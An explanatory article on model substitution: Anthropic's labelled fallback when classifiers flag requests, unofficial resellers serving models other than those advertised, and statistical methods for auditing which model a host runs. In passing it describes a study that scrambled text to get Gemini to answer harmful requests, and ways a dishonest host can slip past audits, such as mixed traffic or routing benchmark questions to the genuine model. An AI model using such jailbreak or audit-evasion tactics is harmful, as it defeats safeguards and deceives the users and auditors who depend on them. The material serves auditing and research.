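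Later evidence suggests that a visible restriction can also be fairly precise. By September Anthropic counted language-model development among the categories with few false positives, so it charges for refusals in that category even when they produce no output. It published no false-positive rate. Anthropic had also refined the classifiers for three months by then, so the evidence is compatible with its claim that a good visible safeguard takes time. But it weakens the case for keeping a safeguard hidden after that time has passed.

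The reversal changed the documentation as well as the apps. In the launch-day guide, Bricken and colleagues listed three categories of refusal, none for language-model development. The current documentation has one for it, called frontier_llm. An engineer who asks the same question today may still not get Fable's best answer, but the response will include the reason. Willison welcomed the change and added that Anthropic would do better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

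### The current rules for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since extended labelled fallback to its Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or frontier language-model development to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

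Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, also has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations with approved uses in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. The detailed switching rules Anthropic had published by October in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* covered Fable 5 and 5.1. Under these rules, biology requests went to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, with a visible fallback for a narrow set of language-model development tasks. In June, a flagged biology question had gone to Opus 4.8, so "Fable 5 with fallback" refers to different pairs of models at different dates.

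In the apps, these published rules work the same way for Opus and Fable. Switching is on by default. When the app switches models, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback.

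The classifiers check files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services as well as what the user types, so a request to summarise a web page could trigger a fallback because of what is on the page.

Users can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". The classifiers keep running, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the request or send it to a less capable model. The setting is worth turning off before comparing models, because a missing answer is usually better than one from the wrong model.

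On the API the default is reversed, and a customer who does nothing gets refusals. Customers who want fallback can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three models themselves. Anthropic's choice depends on the category of the refusal and can change as its recommendations change, so it resembles an alias. Naming the model is closer to pinning a snapshot, although the customer can pick only from a permitted list. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the list is Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

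Only a classifier can trigger these API fallbacks. If the requested model is overloaded or the customer has reached a usage limit, the API returns an error. In these situations, ChatGPT has moved people to a smaller model.

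## Unofficial resellers of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models

When ChatGPT or Claude switched models, the company responsible had developed both models and knew which one had answered. An unofficial reseller is a third party that the developer hasn't authorised. It accepts a request for GPT-5, forwards it by a route it doesn't disclose, and returns an answer labelled GPT-5. The customer sees only the answer, the label and the bill, all of which the reseller controls.

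Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether unofficial resale services, which they call shadow APIs, provide the models they advertise. They bought access to eight models from each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed an identity test. The failures are good evidence that something was wrong at several endpoints, but much weaker evidence of which model each one was using.

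### Why people buy from resellers

OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic prohibits sales to regions it doesn't support. Other customers find the official price too high or don't have a payment method the developer accepts. Resellers typically take Alipay or WeChat Pay, and many charge less than the developer.

Some resellers get the real model for almost nothing, so a low price doesn't prove that the model is fake. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes bots that register fake accounts to collect the free credits meant for start-ups, worth up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. The resellers send their customers' prompts through those accounts. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, others split one subscription among several users or open accounts with stolen credit cards, and some also record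 their customers' requests and sell the logs. Tom's Hardware reported that when Anthropic began to require photo ID and a live selfie from some users, suppliers recruited people in poorer countries to complete the check.

### Seventeen resellers in 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues found resellers through the code published with papers accepted in 2024 by two large conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these papers, 2,113 had public code, and 92 projects used a language model's API. In 21 of the 92, the code kept an official model name but sent requests to a reseller's address.

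The researchers then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same addresses. Those projects led to new resellers, and the researchers repeated the search until they found no more. By 6 December 2025 they had found 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They left out services that document their routes, such as Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers.

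Zhang and colleagues chose three of the 17 resellers for testing, labelled A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and sold GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. H was a registered Chinese company. E drew on more than 54 suppliers and openly described some of its endpoints as distilled, degraded or reverse-engineered, so the researchers used only those it labelled official. The three were not a random sample, and the researchers draw no conclusions about the models sold by the other 14. Tom's Hardware nevertheless reported that the researchers had audited all 17.

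### Accuracy through the three resellers

The researchers put the same questions to the resellers and the official services, three times each. The most striking result came from MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The first of the three runs gave these scores:

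| Model | Official service | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 83.8% | 36.9% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.9% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 73.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The other two models came close to their official scores. The main exception was DeepSeek-Chat at reseller A, which lost 10 percentage points on a legal test. The three models lost an average of 15 to 17 points across MedQA and the legal test, but nearly all of that came from Gemini-2.5-flash.

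The resellers differed more from each other on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Their models scored below the official versions by an average of 9.8 points at A, 6.5 at H and 2.6 at E. Reasoning models lost the most points. On AIME, A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official one, and its version of DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 39 points below.

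### How LLMmap names a model

A low score doesn't identify the model behind it, so Zhang and colleagues turned to LLMmap. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, developed this method for security testers who want to know which model runs inside an app. It works in four steps:

1. The tester sends eight fixed questions, chosen because models handle them differently. Useful kinds include "Who created you?", requests for dangerous instructions and sentences that mix languages. A false answer can be as distinctive as a true one. A model called SOLAR, for example, claimed to be GPT-3.
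2. A separate model converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A small neural network condenses the eight pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, which serves as the fingerprint. Its developers trained it on answers given under many system prompts and settings, so that fingerprints from the same model would end up close together.
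4. The program compares the fingerprint with those of known models in a database and returns the name of the nearest one.

In the developers' tests, this procedure picked the right model 91% of the time. The figure fell to 81% for models they had added to the database without retraining the network.

The program always returns the name of the nearest model in its database, even when nothing there is a good match. Pasquini and colleagues therefore tried a separate check for models missing from the database, which was right about 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expanded the database to 60 models and counted an endpoint as failed if the program returned the wrong name. The database didn't include GLM 4.6 or Grok 4 Fast, both among the 20 most used models on OpenRouter that November, so an endpoint that served either of them would have matched some other model.

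### What the eleven mismatches show

The distances in the table below help separate good matches from poor ones. A smaller distance means a closer match, and the last column shows how far the official service was from its own entry in the database.

| Model sold | Nearest match | Reseller | Distance | Official service's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E | 20.9, 23.5 | 13.1 |
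| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E | 17.0, 14.1 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H | 19.0, 22.7 | 17.0 |

The endpoints that resellers A and E sold as GPT-5 are very unlikely to have run GLM-4-9B, the small open-weight model they were matched to. The match was poor, and both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3% on that test. The endpoints more probably served a strong model missing from the database, or GPT-5 itself with different instructions or settings. If they had run GLM-4-9B, this would be the worst fraud in the table, because that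 model costs very little to run. Zhang and colleagues still present GPT-5 at A as an example of a cheap model sold at the full price.

The case against reseller A's DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoint is stronger, because two kinds of evidence agree. At the time, DeepSeek-Reasoner was the same model as DeepSeek-Chat, V3.2, with a reasoning stage added. The endpoint's answers resembled DeepSeek-Chat's, and its AIME score fell by 39 points, as one would expect with reasoning switched off. Customers weren't getting the reasoning they had paid for, though the weights may have been right.

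Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored almost as high as GPT-4o-mini on GPQA (42.9% against 44.6%) but much lower on AIME (3.3% against 14.4%). A customer who checked this endpoint with GPQA alone might therefore not have noticed a difference.

In four of the eleven mismatches, the nearest match was a more expensive model than the one advertised. Reseller H sold GPT-5-mini for $0.27 per million input tokens and $2.18 per million output tokens, but the nearest match was GPT-5, for which OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10. H would have lost money on every request if it had paid OpenAI's prices. It might have had free credits, or LLMmap might have confused the two closely related models. Profit is a better explanation for reseller A's Gemini-2.0-flash, which cost seven times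 Google's price. At that price, A could have served the newer Gemini-2.5-flash and still made money.

All three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the identity test, even though their MedQA scores had fallen sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but cut its reasoning to save money. That alone seems unlikely to explain a score of 37%, since DeepSeek-Chat got 73% on the same test without a reasoning stage. The resellers' results were also very similar, agreeing with Google's service on whether an answer was right or wrong for 49.57% to 49.65% of the questions. That suggests a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier, hidden instructions or a fault in how the test handled resellers' replies. LLMmap can't distinguish between these causes, because it was designed to recognise a model despite such changes.

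### How many flags are right

To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed the substitution in the second group 5% of the time.

As in the earlier colour question example, the share of correct flags depends on how many endpoints cheat. If 100 out of 1,000 cheat, LLMmap catches 95 of them but also flags 27 of the 900 honest endpoints, so about 78% of its 122 flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 cheat, it catches 19 and flags about 29 honest ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

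If the false-alarm rate is 3%, 24 honest endpoints should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms can't explain 11 failures. But the rate may be much higher outside the researchers' own trial. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, and it wrongly flagged 5 (31%). When they varied the system prompts and other settings, it flagged 19 of 30. Their figures are also uncertain, because they tested few endpoints and were promoting a rival method.

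With a 31% false-alarm rate and the same 5% miss rate, LLMmap would flag about 281 of the 900 honest endpoints, and only a quarter of all flags would be correct. In a group of 24 honest endpoints, the chance of 11 or more failing would be about one in ten, so the eleven failures alone don't establish how common substitution was. The endpoints that also lost accuracy, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner at A, deserve more suspicion than the rest.

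### Later audits of other resellers

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) later found similar problems using different methods. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, they trained a program to recognise models from how they reason and format their answers. It recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. Across the nine commercial services that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below half at three of them. Another service charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices implied.

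Fang and colleagues' method uses questions about obscure facts for which a model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven were Claude endpoints, while all 13 GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek endpoints passed. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' earlier audit, which tested different platforms and model versions, but it shows that a failure rate from three resellers can be far off for others.

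The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which are both still current. It used questions that these models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Nine resellers gave answers that differed from the official ones for at least one model. In the worst case, Opus 5 got 41% right through a reseller and 100% through the official service. Some of the gaps were small, and one disappeared when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers.

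They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later and flagged six of the nine again. One reseller that had passed the first time now returned answers for GPT-6 Astra that scored 25 points below the official ones. It sometimes answered that events in 2025 and 2026 hadn't happened yet, but answered the same questions correctly at other times. That would fit a reseller that sent part of its traffic to an older model.

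Wu and colleagues also simulated such mixing. When they replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, their method detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

For a question that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, three resellers reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden system prompt, which might also explain some of the weaker answers, or the resellers could have inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the three, and it charged customers for the extra tokens.

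The audits' findings on price differ. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between what a reseller charged and how much accuracy its endpoints lost, but they had only 24 endpoints. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on seven platforms and flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on five of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive ones. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap resellers and two of ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. Together the later audits suggest that a discount is a warning sign, although resellers that charge full price can also be flagged.

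Testing has also become cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the colour question into practice, using letters and numbers as well as colours. Five such questions, repeated for a total of 250 requests, cost less than five cents. However, a changed system prompt can trigger this test too.

### Papers that name a model they may not have used

If a paper reports results for GPT-5 but the answers came through a reseller, neither its authors nor its readers can be sure that GPT-5 wrote them. Other researchers may then fail to reproduce the results, or may cite another model's results as GPT-5's.

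Zhang and colleagues tried to trick Gemini-2.5-flash into answering harmful requests by scrambling the text. Responses from the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from resellers scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model resists this attack better than it does.

The audit doesn't show that any of the 187 papers reported wrong results. It tested three resellers between September and December 2025, and nobody knows which models they or the other resellers served when the papers' experiments ran. Zhang and colleagues kept the papers anonymous and sent their authors what they called provenance alerts, not allegations of misconduct. They estimated that repeating the experiments in 30% of the papers, a share assumed for illustration, would have a direct cost of $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. Some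 experiments can't be repeated through the same service because four of the 17 resellers have closed.

The first recommendation is to use the official service wherever possible. Researchers who can't should test the reseller before the study and at least every few thousand requests during it. Zhang and colleagues advise them to combine LLMmap with Model Equality Testing, a statistical comparison of two sets of answers, and to run a benchmark at least three times. These researchers should also publish the endpoint's address, the claimed model version, the date and the raw answers, so that others can check the results later even if the tests are inconclusive.

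The recommended tests are strict because a single flag is enough to reject an endpoint. At the error rates in the controlled trial, about 7.5% of honest endpoints would fail at least one of LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, if the errors were independent. That rate is acceptable for a researcher choosing a supplier, but a single flag would be weak grounds for accusing a reseller of fraud.

Both tests are also hard to use in practice because they need answers from the official service for comparison, and many researchers turn to resellers because they can't use that service. A co-author in a country where the developer sells access could collect those answers, but could then run the whole experiment through the official service instead.

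## Testing whether a host serves the open-weight model it names

Auditors who can't use a model's official service can run the model themselves if it is open-weight, and collect as many genuine answers as they like. They can also calculate how likely the genuine model was to write each answer a host returned, which allows stronger tests. However, the largest models need so much hardware that researchers have mostly tested small and medium-sized ones.

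### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, for example ten times each. If both run the same model, an answer from the host should resemble an answer from the reference about as much as two reference answers resemble each other.

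The test measures this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. With P for the reference and Q for the host, the formula is:

MMD(P, Q) = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

S(P, P) is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, S(Q, Q) between two host answers, and S(P, Q) between a reference answer and a host answer. Each S is an expected value, E[k(y, y′)], where k scores the similarity of answers y and y′. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token, or the same character if the host returns only text.

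Suppose that models A and B always answer the colour question from the first section with "blue" or "red", and that A says "blue" 60% of the time and B says it 40% of the time. Two answers from A match 52% of the time, as do two from B, but one from each matches 48% of the time. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48, or 0.08. For two samples from A, it would be zero on average.

A real sample rarely gives an MMD of exactly zero, so the auditor has to know how large a value chance alone can produce. In a permutation test, the auditor pools the host's and the reference's answers to each prompt, shuffles them into two new sets, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the host runs the genuine model, it makes no difference which answers came from where, so the original MMD should look like the shuffled ones. If the auditor flags the host only when fewer than 5% of the shuffles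 give an MMD at least as large as the original, they will wrongly flag a genuine host about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves, by quantizing them or adding a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4%, but power depended heavily on the alteration. When the test compared characters, it detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more often than chance.

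In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models at nine hosts. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. They flagged eleven: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two of four at Groq, one of four at Fireworks and one of two at Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The researchers did not show any host the results before publication.

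The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as Llama 3 8B's outputs differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The published examples suggest a simpler explanation than a different model. Asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, Meta's weights gave three answers that all began differently, while Perplexity gave three that all named the same publisher and year. A setting that makes the model's choices more predictable could have this effect without any change to the weights.

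### Why honest hosts give different answers

That setting is the temperature, which software applies to the model's probabilities before picking each token. A lower temperature favours the more likely tokens. At temperature 1, model A outputs "blue" 60% of the time. At 0.5, it outputs "blue" 69% of the time with the same weights. Customers can request a temperature, but some hosts ignore the request.

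Hosts make other choices, often without documenting them. They may exclude very unlikely tokens, penalize repetition, or add a default system prompt. They use different hardware and software, which round numbers differently, and some quantize the weights.

The same model can write different text at different hosts, even when the software is set to always pick the likeliest token. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts with this setting and never got exactly the same output as from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

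A trivial difference can make an endpoint fail a test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the MMD test on Mistral 7B as served by Hugging Face, and it flagged the endpoint in every trial. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

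### Anthropic's serving bugs

Providers can also change a model's answers by accident. The best-documented case involves Claude, which isn't open-weight, but any host could have the same kind of fault. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users during that period had at least one message misrouted. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make the software skip the most likely next token.

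Anthropic had not meant to change any model, and it denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. It runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that outside developers had pointed to this as a challenge. On 12 September the company announced that it had identified the causes in *Model output quality* (2025), a post on its status page.

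The result of a test would have depended heavily on when it was run. A sample of 200 Sonnet 4 requests would have contained one or two misrouted ones when the problem began in August and about 32 in the worst hour. An auditor who passed the service after an early test would have been right about almost all of its answers that day, but many answers three weeks later would have been misrouted.

A second case, in spring 2026, affected the app but not the API endpoint. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort level. From 26 March a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which turned out to lower performance on one of its coding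 evaluations by 3%. It had undone all three changes by 20 April. Anyone who tested the endpoint during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code under the same model names were getting worse answers.

### Mixed traffic and lower precision

Mixing models weakens the MMD test, as it did the test with the colour question. Cai and colleagues simulated a host that sent only some requests to an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. When 20% of requests went to the 8-bit version, the MMD test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

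The formula shows why the power drops so fast. If a host sends a share r of its traffic to another model, the MMD shrinks to r² times its full value. In the colour example, replacing a fifth of A's answers with B's reduces the MMD from 0.08 to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth of its full value.

Other tests on text did no better with quantized models. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt with a false name often changed even that answer.

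Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to precision. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and the 8-bit version 77.8%, a difference that a customer might reasonably not care about. But 8-bit precision lowered the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%, so a loss of precision that barely affects one model or task can matter for another. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

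Token probabilities carry more information than text. If the host returns them, the auditor can compare them with those of the genuine weights, which tends to reveal even quantization. But the values also shift slightly with hardware and software, so small differences prove little. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no probabilities, and two returned them only for the chosen token. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test worked reliably against a determined host, and looked to hardware proof instead.

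Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test uses the genuine model's probabilities to check a host that returns only text. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the host and 100 from the reference copy. The auditor scores each answer by how far down the genuine model's list of likely tokens its words come, then ranks all 101 answers by score. If the host runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts its positions should spread out evenly. An uneven spread, such as too many answers near one end, suggests that the host is not running the genuine model.

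This test needs only one request per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary questions from real users, which makes the audit harder for a host to spot. It was also more powerful in most trials. Averaged over all possible shares of substituted answers, its power against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B was 39%, compared with 21% for the MMD test. Both tests were useless against the 8-bit version, with power of 5% and 4%. On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials.

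### How API-TAIL separates settings from substitution

Neither of these tests was designed to allow for the full range of settings that an honest host might use. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addressed this directly. A host's settings tend to shift all its answers together, making them all a little more or less predictable. If the host sends a tenth of its requests to another model, most answers stay as they were and a few stand out. API-TAIL corrects for the common shift and then counts the answers that still stand out:

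1. The auditor collects one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts and uses the genuine weights to calculate the probability of every token in them. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal.
2. Each answer gets a score, z = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation. The expected total is the average surprisal that tokens picked by the genuine model would have at the same points in the text, added up over the answer.
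3. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This corrects for the host's settings as if they were all a change of temperature.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
5. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each one, the auditor finds the count that an honest host would exceed at most 5% of the time. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold.

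Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The expected total is 100, with a standard deviation of 12, so an answer with a total of 142 scores 3.5 and counts as surprising. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one honest answer in 740 would score above 3. Real settings produce more of these, so the thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers in 200. A host that sends a tenth of its requests elsewhere returns about 20 substituted answers in 200, and fewer than half of them need to count as surprising for the test to flag the host.

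Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 ordinary OpenRouter endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They tested answers of up to 30 tokens and answers of up to 400 with the host's default settings. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, and most were below 1%. These rates assume that each endpoint served the model it named. The researchers could not confirm this, but the documentation and a short check revealed nothing unusual.

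To measure power, they mixed real answers from other models into genuine answers that they had generated themselves. The table shows how often the test caught a 10% share of substituted answers with 200 requests:

| Model advertised | Model substituted | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
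| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The three failures all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model advertised. In the worst one, which used long answers from the developer's platform, more requests hardly helped. With 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, the test detected the substitution only 7% of the time. The same model from another host was much easier to detect, so the developer's default settings probably contributed. API-TAIL counts only unusually surprising answers, and a substitute whose settings keep its text predictable may produce very few. A host that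 advertises a new release but still runs the previous one might therefore pass.

When the researchers did not fit the temperature, the test's power to detect the main substitute fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. The set of legitimate configurations also had to include repetition penalties, because the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer applies one. Without them, the test would have flagged that endpoint 27% of the time on short answers.

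Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test on the short answers, with thresholds set from the same configurations. Neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions. Mei and colleagues developed a rival method, but their result is plausible because a threshold high enough to pass every legitimate temperature and penalty setting also passes a small share of substituted answers.

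Someone still has to decide which configurations are legitimate. Mei and colleagues counted 4-bit weights as legitimate, and the three hosts that openly served Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits passed almost every time. That is the right result for a customer who only wants to know whether the model is Qwen3.8-27B. A customer who pays extra for full precision would need a different set of legitimate configurations and probably a different test. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, so an auditor can afford to run it twice with different sets.

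### Tool choices and hidden instructions

One host in the API-TAIL study documented that it added its own system prompt. The test flagged this host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, although it may well have run the genuine weights. Hidden instructions mislead tests that examine output text because they can change the wording of almost every answer.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by keeping the weights of five small models fixed and changing only the system prompt. The three prompts were a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the weights had not changed, every flag in these 15 comparisons was a false alarm about the model. Model Equality Testing raised ten, the rank-based test raised eight, and an adapted version of LLMmap, the method from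 the reseller audit, raised three. With the single space, Model Equality Testing flagged three of the five models.

AgentProv compares models by the tools they choose instead of the text they write. Models that work as agents can call tools, such as a calendar or an email service, by returning a structured command. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and makes a request that doesn't favour any of them. Models pick up consistent preferences in training. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools and keeps their descriptions equally long, so a preference for the first or best-described tool doesn't distort the result.

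A full audit uses 20 such situations with 50 requests each. The auditor calculates how often the model picked each tool, adds up the squared differences from the reference copy's shares, and runs a permutation test. This statistic is again an MMD, which here treats two choices as similar only if they are identical. A system prompt about tone changes how a model writes an email much more than which email service it picks. AgentProv raised one false alarm in the 15 comparisons, or 7%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be several times higher, but the gap between one false alarm and ten is too large to attribute to chance.

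AgentProv also separated all 630 pairs of 36 small open-weight models, and it wrongly flagged none of the 36 when Wang and colleagues compared each with itself. The two text tests separated all 630 pairs too, so AgentProv's advantage is its resistance to hidden prompts. It also works with services that return only the tool command and no text.

AgentProv is much weaker against partial substitution. It passed a mixture in which GPT-4o-mini gave half of the answers in place of GPT-4o, and another in which GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4 for 60% of requests. API-TAIL can often detect a substituted share of 10%, but it needs the model's weights, whereas AgentProv can use an official API as its reference. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv this way to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own service, and all nine matched.

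Their results for nine open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter were less clear. Seven passed AgentProv, two passed the rank-based test and one passed Model Equality Testing. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. Token counts offer further evidence, as they did with the resellers. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the requests should have used, which suggests that hidden text was added, and four of those five passed AgentProv. In a wider scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% reported counts that did not match the model's official format.

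A hidden prompt can still matter to a customer, as the changed prompt in Claude Code did. A host that passes AgentProv but fails a text test may be serving the right model with instructions the customer never agreed to. The customer can easily check for this using the token count.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

The cheapest tests need only a one-word answer. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models on OpenRouter in four languages, using ten simple tasks such as naming a random number, colour or city. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o mostly gave 42, 37 or 57.

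A model's fingerprint is how often it gives each answer. Bruckner compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two fingerprints are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. At the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 requests. The whole survey of about 326,000 answers cost $34.44.

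Those error rates somewhat understate how often an audit of hosts would be wrong. To represent an honest endpoint, Bruckner compared two halves of the same model's answers, collected over the same period and through the same mix of hosts. The typical divergence between those halves was 0.14, compared with 0.23 between two hosts of the same model and 0.46 between different models. An auditor who takes the reference fingerprint from another host will therefore have an error rate above 7.3%.

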